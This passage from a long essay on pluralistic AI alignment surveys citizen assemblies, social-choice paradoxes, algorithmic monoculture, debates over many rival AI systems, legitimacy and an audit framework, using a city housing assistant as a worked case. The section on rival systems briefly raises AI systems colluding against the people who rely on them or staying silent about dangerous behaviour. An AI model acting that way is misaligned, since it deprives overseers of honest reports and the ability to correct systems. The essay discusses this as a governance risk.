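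These results come from simulations, but they suggest an unfairness that equal numbers of agents wouldn't prevent. On Mill Street, a trader who knew how to instruct an agent could pull the result towards her own preference, while a neighbour with an equally good case sent an agent that was polite and brief. In the human experiment, 80 per cent of participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested this, and it wouldn't stop anyone from paying for a better model.

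People might also treat agents differently. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players did worse when the researchers described them to others as AI, even as a delegate for a human. Most of the gap was associated with worse terms in the agreements they joined, and it was larger when players described as human were in the majority. The experiment tested the effect of the description, not how real agents bargain. Still, the wheelchair user might get a worse deal if she sent an agent because she couldn't reach the building while most residents came to the meeting in person.

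An agent that has interviewed a resident has her input and permission, which a simulated resident lacks. But she isn't present to answer an argument that nobody anticipated. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

### A council and a global assembly

Opinion polls are another cheap way to consult the public, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that they give only a broad indication of what people think about competing proposals. He and others want to give randomly chosen citizens time to study the question.

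Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States. Its 100 members would be representative of the country and would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates, and a company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of them. Developers and research organisations could submit candidates, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models behave under each candidate but wouldn't make the choice. A later council could keep, amend or replace the three constitutions.

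For those contracts, the council would be at about L4 if officials couldn't overrule it, because each new council would make a binding choice on a regular schedule. Developers could still write whatever they liked for other customers, though Frazier expects many of those customers to want the same standard. Council members would select rather than draft, which spares them much technical work. But they couldn't choose a principle that no candidate contains, so it matters a good deal whether ordinary groups could gather 100,000 signatures.

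In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a global citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and national governments. It would help set the pace of AI development rather than the rules for a particular model. Their case centers on competition between developers, which they compare to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and each is tempted to leave for a hare only if he doubts the others, so they need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires verification and a witness whom every party believes, and that evaluators working for the companies can't reassure a rival government.

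The argument works only if every important developer and government prefers a shared slowdown to being ahead. If one of them would rather race no matter what the others do, it won't change its mind even if it believes the witness. An assembly might still help by making that refusal public, but it would then be pressuring a government rather than reassuring it.

### What can go wrong

The most common complaint about public participation is tokenism, where people give their time and nothing changes. The examples above partly support this complaint, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each kept the final decision. Moving to L2 would help even if a company isn't ready to give up its veto, because the company would have to say in advance what could justify a rejection and couldn't invent a reason after seeing an unwelcome result.

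Even fair random selection can leave out small groups. If 2 per cent of residents use wheelchairs, a randomly chosen panel of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them, and a council of 100 has a 13 per cent chance. Reserving seats would guarantee their inclusion, but it can exhaust them. Suppose a district has 5,000 residents, 100 of whom use wheelchairs, and the city holds ten panels of 50 there every year. If each panel reserves five seats for wheelchair users, they will serve about once every two years on average, while other residents will serve about once every eleven. The city could reduce this consultation fatigue by paying participants, holding panels only on decisions that affect people who can't opt out, and letting the same panel deal with related questions.

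A company or lobby can capture a panel without interfering with the vote, by influencing what the panel hears and which options it considers. Under Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and developers would write some of the options. Ovadya and colleagues note that outside specialists often run such processes, much as vendors supply election systems. That helps, but if the company pays the specialists and can replace them, they have a reason to favor its interests. A city could publish everything the panel read and let opponents of the company's preferred rule choose some of the witnesses.

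Even an honest and well-informed majority can treat a minority badly. If 60 members of a council always vote together, the other 40 lose every vote, even though each member's vote counts equally. Binding decisions increase this danger because they remove the company's veto, which may have been the minority's last protection. Ovadya and colleagues recognise that human rights, the rule of law and institutional checks support democratic equality, and their framework allows outside limits on what a process may decide. Such limits could leave a panel free to decide when the assistant may argue for a plan, but bar it from letting the assistant deceive disabled residents.

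Another protection is to require a two-thirds majority for some decisions. That makes it harder for 60 people to impose a new rule on 40, but it also helps to preserve the existing rule, which the company probably wrote. A right of appeal doesn't favor the existing rule in this way, but the appeal body needs limits on its own power. Contractualists would add that, beyond counting votes, the panel owes the 40 a justification they can't reasonably reject.

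### Keeping to the procedure

A developer that gives people a part in a decision is accountable to them. It has to follow the procedure it announced and respond to the result. It fails them if it changes the panel's remit halfway through, withholds relevant evidence, or drops a recommendation without explanation. To make such failures visible, it should publish how it chose participants, what they read, their unedited conclusions, and what it did with each conclusion. OpenAI released the data from its 2025 exercise, so outsiders can at least compare its account of what people wanted with what participants wrote.

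What counts as an answer depends on the level. At L1, the developer must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. At L2, it must also show that the rejection met the conditions it had set. From L3, it must carry out the decision. If the developer breaks the procedure, the remedy is to repeat the part that went wrong or restore the rule that participants chose.

Suppose a panel of 50 residents votes by 30 to 20 to let the assistant argue for the council's plan without being asked. The wheelchair user, who voted against, can't complain to the developer just because she lost. But if she had submitted evidence that the assistant never mentions disabled parking when it argues for the plan, and the organisers hadn't shown it to the panel, she could demand that the panel see it and vote again.

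## Spreading power over many institutions and systems

A second vote by the panel would still produce one rule for one assistant. The disability charity might prefer to run its own assistant, trained on its own evidence, which could argue for disabled parking whatever the panel decided.

The charity would be acting on the claim that pluralism needs many AI systems under separate control, because no single system can represent everyone. A different claim is that the firms, markets, regulators and professions around a system must respond to plural values themselves, because they decide what the system is for and what happens to its advice. A city can meet one of these requirements without the other. It could have three assistants and a department that ignores two of them, or one assistant and a department that must answer objections from several independent bodies.

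### Many centres of decision

Political pluralists want to divide power among many groups and bodies so that none of them can decide everything. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied such divisions in practice. She used the term polycentric governance for systems in which many decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another as they compete, cooperate and settle disputes. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared American police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Small and medium-sized departments usually did better than large ones at patrols and other direct services, while crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale. Her work therefore supports matching an organisation's size to its task rather than always preferring smaller organisations.

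*Positive Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to AI. A "values chokepoint" forms when the institution that trains a model builds in one set of baseline values before anyone else adapts it. Chinese law creates one by requiring generative AI to follow the Communist Party's core socialist values. A chokepoint can also form without government action. If the city, the traders and the charity all build on one company's base model, the assumptions about accessibility built into it reach all three. The paper proposes a polycentric alternative in which several forces shape different base models from the start.

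In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) question whether a society needs shared goals. They think societies hold together because they have ways to prevent and resolve conflict, including a common sense of what is appropriate. What is appropriate varies with place and role, so an assistant for writing fantasy games can describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. People maintain and change these norms by approving and disapproving of one another's behaviour. A central developer could hardly write all the norms down, because people can't put some of them into words, such as how close to stand in conversation. Leibo and colleagues also suspect that aiming for alignment may let one group impose its values on others.

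This is a better argument for local correction than for separate ownership, because a single company's assistant could follow one set of norms in a comedy club and another in a kindergarten. But the company could withdraw the kindergarten's version at any time, and separate control would protect against that. Separate control could also entrench bad behaviour, since norms can stabilise it, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. A community with its own assistant could use it to shut out some of its members, who would then need an outside body to appeal to.

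### Whether one system can be fair to everyone

*Unified AI alignment is impossible* (Henselmans, Libert and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody can fairly align a single system to many stakeholders. The paper links the obstacle to paradoxes like one Amartya Sen published in 1970, but adds that no such paradox arises when every stakeholder prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it.

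Sen's paradox concerns a rule for ranking options that has to meet three conditions:

1. It works for any combination of individual preferences, without ever ranking options in a circle.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the rule.
3. At least two people each have the final say over some private matter. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) gives the colour of someone's wallpaper as an example.

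No rule can meet all three conditions. Suppose one assistant serves both Ruth, who is devout, and her irreverent neighbour Max, and must decide who receives a daily piece of religious satire. Ruth would rather receive it herself, even though she would dislike it, than let Max enjoy it. Max thinks Ruth needs it more than he does.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Nobody gets it | Only Ruth | Only Max |
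| Max | Only Ruth | Only Max | Nobody gets it |

Ruth and Max are each entitled to decide what they read. Ruth would choose not to read, so "nobody" must rank above "only Ruth". Max would choose to read, so "only Max" must rank above "nobody". But both of them prefer "only Ruth" to "only Max", so every option ranks below another.

Giving them separate assistants doesn't remove the conflict. Ruth's assistant would block the satire and Max's would deliver it, so only Max would get it, even though both would prefer that only Ruth got it. Separate systems protect private choices here by giving up the second condition. A single system could do the same by letting each user control their own settings, so Sen's theorem doesn't show that pluralism needs many systems.

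Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* nevertheless draws on Sen's theorem to recommend AIs tailored to individuals, provided that someone limits their effects on other people. That would suit Ruth and Max, but not Mill Street, where the whole dispute is about effects on other people.

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, start from the premise that groups can hold coherent moral judgments that conflict about the same action in the same context. Suppose one group thinks an assistant must tell parents about a teenager's pregnancy and another thinks it must not. No single policy can satisfy both, and telling a random half of parents as a compromise would probably appal both groups. Each group could have its own assistant, but that wouldn't help a teenager whose parents belonged to different groups. Habib and colleagues recommend explicit procedures,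 along with evaluations that keep disagreement visible.

Arrow's theorem also applies to groups of systems. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) infers that no protocol for debate between AI agents can guarantee a collectively fair outcome. As with a single system, this follows only if the protocol relies on rankings and if fairness means meeting all of Arrow's conditions. Halpern and colleagues use such theorems more practically, to identify which desirable properties a particular training method violates. The best argument for separate control, which doesn't depend on any theorem, is that it stops one organisation from changing or withdrawing everybody's assistant.

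### Different companies, similar answers

Having different institutions control AI systems provides variety only if the systems themselves differ. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters, a large one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

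Metaphors are weak evidence about values. The benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues is more relevant. Someone who consulted all eight models it tested would find many more viewpoints than any one model provides, but nearly a third of the viewpoints would still be missing.

Models can differ sharply in how they respond to the same dilemma. Libert and colleagues gave nine models from 2026 or earlier three dilemmas, each with five wordings and five levels of stakes. In one, a customer asked a financial company's assistant about the company's data policy, but the company had told the assistant to link to the policy rather than explain it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the customer the information nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 withheld it in 85 to 90 per cent of runs, so a company choosing between the two would have a meaningful choice.

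But six of the nine models chose almost at random on that dilemma. Across the study, rewording a dilemma without changing anything morally relevant shifted one model's rate of choosing an action by as much as 99 percentage points. A city that tried two vendors' assistants once each could easily mistake this instability for a difference in values. Similar behaviour also isn't always a fault. In a dilemma about a chemical spill, every model that wasn't already intervening nearly every time became more willing to intervene as the harm increased, and a city is unlikely to want an assistant that becomes less willing.

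Similar systems are more dangerous when they make the same mistakes. Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same or very similar algorithms by many decision-makers. Suppose three letting agents each use software that rejects 10 per cent of good tenants. If the errors are independent, one good tenant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If the agents use the same software, 100 in 1,000 are. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can make worse hires overall by adopting the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than their own judgment.

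King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes research arguing that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, so people should rely on a diverse ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another. The systems could do this only if they make different mistakes. If the city's, the traders' and the charity's assistants all define access by kerbs, their agreement that Mill Street will remain accessible is no more reliable than one assistant's opinion. To provide an independent check, the charity's assistant would need different evidence or a different base model.

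### From connection to quarterly revenue

Even systems that differ widely from one another can serve people badly if the organisations around them reward the wrong things. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of a user who wants meaningful connection. Suppose she and an old friend both use a social app funded by adverts. The table compares a day when they meet for dinner and never open the app with a day when each scrolls through it alone for 40 minutes.

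| Who is judging | What counts | Dinner | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friends | Meaningful connection | Yes | No |
| The recommender system | Engagement | 0 minutes | 80 minutes |
| The company | Daily active users | 0 | 2 |
| The market | Quarterly revenue | No adverts sold | Adverts sold |

The recommender can't observe friendship, so its developers train it on what it can observe. The managers judge the developers by the number of users, and investors judge the managers by revenue. Everyone except the two friends does better if they stay at home. The recommender could do exactly what its company wants and still produce this result. Ten competing apps that all sold adverts would be no better, because investors would see an app that was good at getting people to meet as a failure.

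*Full-Stack Alignment* gives two other reasons why institutions lose sight of what people value. Some collective goals are hard to express. When political pressure focuses on school test scores, for instance, voters and parents argue about how to raise them and may never discuss whether they want more creative citizens. Institutions also correct themselves slowly, since regulation and democratic feedback can take years or decades while technology changes quickly.

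The paper proposes using thick models of value at every level, so that the company and its investors would get a better account of what users want. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because investors who understood the friendship perfectly might still prefer the advertising revenue. Somebody outside the company, such as a regulator that can restrict a harmful design, needs the power to make the company act on that account.

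Professions can provide a similar check. A hospital doctor can refuse an improper order partly because she owes duties to her patients and doesn't get her licence from the hospital. If access consultants had the same independence, one could refuse to certify a plan for Mill Street that counted only kerbs, even if the department had asked for it. Professions also have their own interests, including their fees, so the public needs a way to challenge them too.

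### Whether rival systems keep one another safe

In *Plural AI*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that many competing systems would also be safer than a few. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk from AI and wants people to use their own AIs to check each other's. He believes competition between companies with closed models already reduces the danger of monopoly, and models anyone can download reduce it further. In his view, broad access would also help defenders secure their own software, although he expects intrusions to get worse in the near term because attackers adapt quickly.

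Naam compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He quotes a 1501 papal order that called for full control over printing because presses could spread evils as well as useful books. He argues that people in power have often called a technology dangerous when it mainly threatened them.

The opposing argument is that shared limits become harder to keep as more organisations gain the power to break them. If 50 developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing a catastrophic system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and racing between developers could raise the risk. As in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, a developer that would prefer a common pause may still cut corners if it doubts that its rivals will stop.

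Rival systems might catch some of these failures, but only if the checking system detects the problem and somebody has the authority to stop the system it reports. The systems might also cooperate against the people who rely on them. Once a developer has published a model for download, nobody can recall all the copies.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. This test is clear but demanding, because a model that helped a small group kill a million people would not meet it. The evidence might also come after the model was already on thousands of computers. His opponents face a similar problem, since a company or government with a monopoly on powerful AI could be very hard to remove.

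Advocates of tight control should reconsider if rival systems reliably caught dangerous behaviour before it caused harm, including in tests where those systems could gain by staying silent. It should also weaken their case if, after powerful models became widely available, defenders consistently repaired flaws faster than attackers exploited them, or if competing developers kept to an expensive safety limit for years.

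Pluralism about values doesn't require giving everyone the most dangerous capabilities. The city, the traders and the charity could run assistants with different priorities while all obeying one rule against helping people make biological weapons. Enforcing that rule would mean accepting some of the central power that Naam distrusts. That seems worthwhile where a single failure could be irreversible, but it doesn't justify putting all advice about streets under the same control.

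### People who cannot leave

Naam also argues that the cost of switching between AI providers can stay close to zero. That would help a resident who disliked the assistant on her phone, but the wheelchair user has no contract with the vendor that advises the department. Changing her own assistant would not affect the closure of Mill Street. She would have to move to another city to escape the department's choice, and that city might use the same software.

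*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* describes a more serious case. Some police forces use software that predicts crime from past arrests, which reflect where the police chose to look. The communities most affected by the software's mistakes have the least opportunity to correct them, and they can't switch to another police force.

Leaving can also make things worse for the people who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when the customers who care most about quality leave, an organisation loses the people most likely to complain. If the wealthiest disabled residents bought private transport and stopped attending meetings about Mill Street, the department would hear fewer objections.

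Even a system that gives everyone good advice can lack legitimacy. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines legitimacy as the widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that it is exercised rightfully. A system can be aligned, in that it safely pursues the right objectives, and still leave open who had the right to set them. Abiri's main example is social media, which let far more people speak and organise but left many of them asking why a handful of firms should govern speech online. Meta's Oversight Board can make the company's decisions about posts less arbitrary, but Abiri thinks such bodies can't justify Meta having that power. Competition doesn't answer this objection either, because all the competing companies may lack public authority.

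Suppose the assistant finds a plan that gives Mill Street cleaner air, keeps the shops busy and preserves every disabled parking space. The wheelchair user would benefit, but the argument from equal standing would still apply, because the vendor's staff had privately decided how to weigh those benefits.

Abiri proposes that public bodies with recognised authority should make the important rules, explain them in terms people understand, and give anyone affected an impartial review. The city council could adopt the assistant's rules, publish its reasons and a record of changes, and appoint a reviewer who can correct both a decision and the rule behind it. These measures could help people judge whether the council deserves their trust, but residents might still accept a biased system because the council had hidden complaints about it. The city therefore also needs evidence that residents knew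 enough to object and were able to.

### Who can stop whom

Institutional pluralism depends on how power is distributed across institutions and systems, so testing a model can't show whether the city has achieved it. The people who can change that distribution are accountable for it, such as the council that signs the contracts and the legislators who decide what regulators may do. They owe an explanation to everyone subject to the arrangement, including people who never use the assistant.

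The arrangement fails if one body can write the categories, run the assistant and reject complaints about both. It can also fail when power is widely spread, if each organisation can blame another. An outsider could check for either problem by asking who can inspect the assistant, who can suspend it and who can overrule its operator. They would also need to know which supposedly independent systems share a base model, and whether an objection from a smaller body has ever changed a decision.

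Suppose the charity's assistant finds that the closure would remove six of the eight disabled spaces on Mill Street. The vendor says it followed the department's specification, the department says it relied on the vendor's assessment, and the council regards the question as technical. Retraining either assistant wouldn't help, because the charity's finding is correct and nobody has to respond to it. The council could instead appoint an access officer whom the department can't dismiss and who can delay the closure until the department answers the charity in writing.

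## Checking a claim that a system is pluralistic

The access officer can't hold anyone to a promise about the Mill Street assistant until she knows what the promise was. When the vendor calls its assistant "pluralistic", it could mean pluralistic about any of the six objects, so a city that asks for proof may receive good evidence about the wrong one.

### Five questions in order

She can check the claim by asking five questions:

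1. What does the system allow more than one of?
2. Whose values, judgments or powers does the claim concern?
3. What evidence would look different if the claim were false?
4. Who could have changed the result, and who still can?
5. What must the developer or operator do if the claim turns out to be false?

The order matters because each answer determines what to ask for next. If the vendor says its assistant matches residents' opinions, she needs a survey and the number of respondents in each group. If it says residents set the assistant's rules, she needs to know whether anyone could overturn their decision, which a survey won't show. A vendor that presents its evidence first can then choose whichever claim the evidence fits.

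Kasirzadeh's *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* helps with the second and fourth questions. Its five headings, from criteria to legitimacy, list the choices that somebody must have made. For the third question, Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting a test. Under this standard, the developer states the objective, the people it compared the model with, how it sampled them and collected their judgments, how it obtained the model's answers, and which metric tests the claim. For any conclusion about a subgroup, it also reports the group's size and the uncertainty. This would prevent many vague claims, but even a perfect report on a model's answers can't show who has the power to overrule the developer.

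The table gives the answers that an operator or developer should have ready for each object.

| Object | Accountable to whom | For what failure | On what evidence | With what remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | People who rely on the advice or bear its costs | Hiding what an option would sacrifice | Rejected options, how each fared on each value, and the weights or principles chosen in advance | Disclose the loss and reconsider the advice |
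| Preferences | People whose rankings or ratings it counts | Miscounting, or using a different rule from the one announced | The rule, the list of options and the raw comparisons | Recount and correct the result |
| Populations | The population it claims to match | Misdescribing a group or omitting a view that many of its members hold | A dated survey with its wording and group sizes | Correct the system or withdraw the claim |
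| Ontologies | People whom the categories describe or affect | Leaving out a meaning they have raised, with no reason and no way to change it | Definitions, reasons and rejected alternatives | Revise the category and rerun the assessment, or stop using it |
| Institutions | Everyone subject to the arrangement | Letting one body control everything, or letting every body blame another | Who can inspect, suspend and overrule, and whether an objection has ever changed a decision | Give an independent body the missing power |
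| Procedures | People with a part in the decision | Breaking the announced procedure or ignoring its result | How participants were chosen, what they read, what they concluded and what happened next | Repeat the faulty step or restore the rule they chose |

Some claims belong in two rows. If the vendor says residents voted on the meaning of "accessible", it is making one claim about categories and another about a procedure, and each needs its own evidence.

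### Evidence for the wrong claim

The most common mistake is to treat evidence about one object as proof of another, such as taking a match with survey results as proof of consent. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) reports that venture-funded firms now sell "synthetic audiences", simulated respondents designed to predict how the public might react to a proposal. A city could reasonably use one to predict which questions residents are likely to ask, such as what a scheme will cost and how long it will take. It would be a mistake to announce public support for the scheme because the simulated residents liked it. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which used data from a South Korean public deliberation about two nuclear reactors, concludes that its results weigh against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

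A system can represent a community's views accurately without the community's consent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should respect communities that don't want AI systems to represent them at all. A developer that closely matched such a community's views would still be doing what the community had asked it not to do.

A survey match may not be good evidence about the population either. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans surveyed about affordable housing. Respondents rated their support, from 1 to 4, for a development two miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. Support was lower for the closer development, and the drop was larger among homeowners than among renters. The table shows this difference for the respondents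 and for Qwen 2.5 14B, the model that came closest to them.

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Republicans | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Independents | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average of the three | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The average met the standard for a match that the researchers had set beforehand. But the model reproduced almost none of the difference between Republican owners and renters and exaggerated the difference among Independents, and these errors partly cancelled in the average. Its answers also varied far less than people's within a typical group. Asking about the nearby site first instead of second changed the model's average by 0.37, more than the effect it was supposed to reproduce. All eight models tested were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a larger commercial model might do better, but its vendor would have to show the same breakdown by subgroup.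 Cai and colleagues think such models could help pilot a survey but shouldn't replace one as evidence about subgroups.

People can also mistake attendance at a workshop for proof that participants had authority over the decision. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much power they gave people. Mushkani places many "participatory" AI projects in the middle of the ladder, where people are asked for feedback but have no share in the decision. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls such tokenism "participation-washing", and *RelAItionship Building* (2025) reports the criticism that it manufactures consent for decisions others made undemocratically.

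To find out whether a workshop's participants had authority, the access officer should ask what would have happened if they had said no. A thank-you letter to them doesn't settle this. Asking what changed afterwards isn't enough either, because participants with real power may simply have agreed with the plan.

Cities can make the same mistake with pictures if they treat residents' approval of a computer-generated image of a leafy, car-free Mill Street as support for the change it shows. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* would let a city use such images to develop ideas if it labels them as synthetic, but would forbid presenting them as evidence of public support.

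The substitution also fails in the other direction. A panel of 50 residents that can veto the assistant's rules has authority, but its vote is poor evidence of what the other residents think, particularly after the panel has spent three days hearing witnesses. A system can also give the right answers without following the values meant to produce them, as *Whose Alignment?* found with organisations.

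### Mushkani's audit

Mushkani proposes a way to organise this kind of evidence, called Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance. It covers five dimensions of a system, from the first definition of the problem to the system's retirement.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological openness | Can affected people contest the categories, measures and definition of the problem? | Reasons for the categories, a log of disputes, and a way to revise them |
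| Epistemic inclusion | Which kinds of knowledge count? | Paid and accessible participation, with lived experience considered alongside technical knowledge |
| Procedural authority | Do participants have power or only a voice? | A documented right to pause, veto or appeal, or to get a response from a named decision-maker |
| Evaluation pluralism | Do the results preserve disagreement? | Distributions, rates of neutral answers and abstentions, and results for subgroups |
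| Lifecycle accountability | Who looks after all this once the system is in use? | An audit schedule, records of complaints, and conditions for revising or retiring the system |

The auditor gives each dimension one of four evidence states, names the document that supports the rating and notes that document's limits. A dimension is *documented* if records directly show both what happened and who had authority. It is *partially documented* if there was some participation or reporting but the authority, the evidence or the means of revision is incomplete. It is *absent* if records that should exist don't, and *unknown* if the auditor has seen too little to tell. If two auditors disagree, they record the disagreement instead of averaging their ratings.

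The distinction between "absent" and "unknown" matters when a vendor refuses to show its maintenance contract. The refusal doesn't prove that the vendor lacks an audit schedule, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that it has one either. Mushkani expects people to overstate procedural authority more than any other dimension. A model card, the document in which a developer describes its model, might disclose every category in the system without showing that anyone outside the company could change one.

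The framework doesn't require a city to accept views that, for example, deny other people equal standing or would help someone harm a particular group. The city should publish each exclusion with its reasons and a way to appeal, and it should preserve any dissent that it can keep safely. Publishing the exclusions makes a floor like the one Kazeev and Phan propose easier to inspect, because critics can see each exclusion and argue about it.

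Nobody has validated the framework. Mushkani says independent auditors have not been shown to agree when using it, it has no calibrated scores, and there is no evidence that using it improves governance. He wants independent raters to try it on other people's systems. The framework also depends heavily on records, so a small charity that listens carefully but writes little down might do worse than a city with immaculate files and a biased appeals officer. For now, it is more useful as a list of documents to request than as a way to certify that a system is pluralistic.

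### A housing assistant within four points

Suppose a city's housing department is considering whether to replace informal housing, built without permits or legal title, with blocks of flats. It consults an assistant that the vendor calls pluralistic. As evidence, the vendor reports that when the assistant answers yes or no to "Do you support the plan?", its overall share of yes answers is within 4 percentage points of the share in a survey of 1,000 residents.

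The access officer asks for the results by type of housing.

| Residents | Share of population | Support in survey | Support according to assistant | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In formal housing | 90% | 60% | 61% | 1 point |
| In informal housing | 10% | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| All | 100% | 57.5% | 61.4% | 3.9 points |

The overall error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, so the vendor's statement is true. But the assistant tells the department that nearly two-thirds of people in informal housing support a plan that nearly two-thirds of them oppose, and those are the people whose homes the city would demolish. The overall figure hides this error because the group is only a tenth of the population, not because errors cancel, as they did when a model swapped the figures for drivers and cyclists. If the assistant were exactly right about everybody else, it could be wrong by 40 points about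 a tenth of the population and still come within 4 points overall. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, it could get every person wrong and move the total by only 2 points.

Residents also attended three workshops, but the vendor had fixed the assistant's categories beforehand, and nobody can appeal against its advice.

The claim about populations therefore fails for the group with the most at stake. If the survey reached people in proportion to their numbers, it included about 100 from informal housing, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so chance doesn't explain the 30-point error. The margin for the whole survey is about 3 points, so even the total is a slightly poor match. The vendor could correct the assistant and publish separate figures for each group. Reducing the informal-housing group's margin to 5 points would take about 250 more interviews, for a total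 of 350. These would cost money and might worry people who fear the city will use their answers to evict them, so the city would need to protect their identities and accept refusals.

As for values, a yes-or-no answer can't show what either choice would sacrifice. The department could require the assistant to explain, for instance, what residents would gain in fire safety and what they would lose if they had to move away from work and relatives. This is probably the least expensive repair, since at first it needs no new data from the public, only staff who know enough to check the explanations. However, the department would have to defend a trade-off that it could previously leave unstated.

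The survey didn't ask residents to rank alternatives, so the vendor has no evidence about their preferences beyond support for one plan. Some residents who said yes might have preferred to repair the existing homes. To find out, the city would have to put several plans on a ballot and announce the counting rule before the vote. Counting the ballots would take much less work than designing realistic plans and estimating their cost.

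The workshops can't change the assistant's categories. Suppose it classifies a household as "adequately housed" only if the household has legal title. Participants could talk about leaking roofs and helpful neighbours at all three workshops without affecting that label. Reopening the definition would take months of paid meetings, and the city would have to redo earlier assessments to compare them with new ones. The city could shorten the delay by reopening only the categories that affect who loses a home. Until it reopens this one, the label looks like ontological flattening.

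On procedure, the workshops reach L1 of the Democracy Levels at most, and only if the department actually considered what people said. The department could start to fix this by naming an official who must answer objections in writing and by allowing appeals to someone outside the department. If 200 households appealed and each case took three hours, one person would need about four months to hear them all. The department might have to postpone demolition until then, which could be expensive but would cost much less than demolishing the wrong homes.

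The case mentions no independent institution. The city could fund a tenants' organisation to inspect the assistant and gather its own evidence, and give an outside body the power to suspend the assistant. The city would pay an annual grant and give up some control over what the public hears about its plans. The grant should run for a fixed term that the housing department can't cut short, or the tenants' organisation will have a reason to soften its criticism.

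Under Mushkani's framework, the auditor would mark no dimension as fully documented. Epistemic inclusion would be partially documented because of the workshops. Ontological openness and procedural authority would be absent. Evaluation pluralism would also be absent, because the vendor's own report gave a single total. If the city hadn't released the maintenance contract, lifecycle accountability would be unknown, though the auditor should still note the lack of an appeal.

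The city can't make all these repairs at once, but it can stop using the assistant's figures today for informal housing, at almost no cost. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* suggests writing such powers into the contract before buying a system. The contract would give the city independent audit rights, list forbidden uses, and name the events that trigger a pause, such as a cluster of complaints that points to systematic harm. After a pause, a memo would record which earlier version the city has restored and which decisions it needs to correct. The proposal assumes that a city will provide the budget and the authority, and acknowledges that officials could follow every procedure without really responding to anyone. It leaves for later research whether cities would use their power to pause.

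After the pause, the contract should require an accurate description of the assistant, such as "within 4 points of a survey on one question, but wrong by 30 points about people in informal housing". A housing officer could act on that description, even though it is less attractive than "pluralistic".

### When the objects conflict

Even with unlimited money, the city couldn't maximise all six kinds of pluralism. Suppose it holds a binding vote on what "adequate housing" means, and 80 per cent of voters choose legal title and piped water. Everybody had an equal vote, so the procedure was pluralistic in an important sense. But the result imposes one definition on everyone, including people who think a home near their work and family is adequate without a title deed. The ontology stays open only if they can reopen the question, but if they can do that whenever they like, the vote isn't binding.

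Mushkani favours "provisional consensus", in which an institution decides, gives public reasons, records dissent and leaves the decision open to revision. The city could fix the definition for two years, also report each assessment under the minority's definition, and reopen the question early if the official definition produced a serious error. This is a good compromise for assessments that the city can run again, but a poor one for demolition, because revising the definition in the third year won't restore a demolished house. For irreversible decisions, the city should hear the challenge before it acts.

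Matching a population can also conflict with protecting a minority. In the housing survey, 57.5 per cent of residents support the plan if each person counts equally. If the two groups count equally, support is the average of 60 and 35, or 47.5 per cent, which is below a majority. Now suppose the city divides people in formal housing into owners and tenants, each with 60 per cent support. The average across the three groups is 51.7 per cent, so the plan has a majority again, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn in general terms that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence under equal weighting.

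They don't conclude that one set of weights is right. Counting people equally estimates how common a view is, while giving the smaller group extra weight might help officials notice an objection they would otherwise miss. The department can use both figures if it labels them correctly, but publishing 47.5 per cent as the level of public support would mislead people.

Another conflict arises if people in informal housing refuse to take part in a survey. Leaving the gap and explaining it would be better than filling it with simulated answers, even though the vendor's assistant would then cover less of the population. The department could still invite the group to send a representative to argue against the plan, which people may be willing to do even if they won't share data about themselves.

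### Choosing what to aim at

A developer can choose between the objects by considering how serious the consequences could be, how easily people can leave, and whether they have to share one decision. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly compares two uses by their stakes and by who has power over whom.

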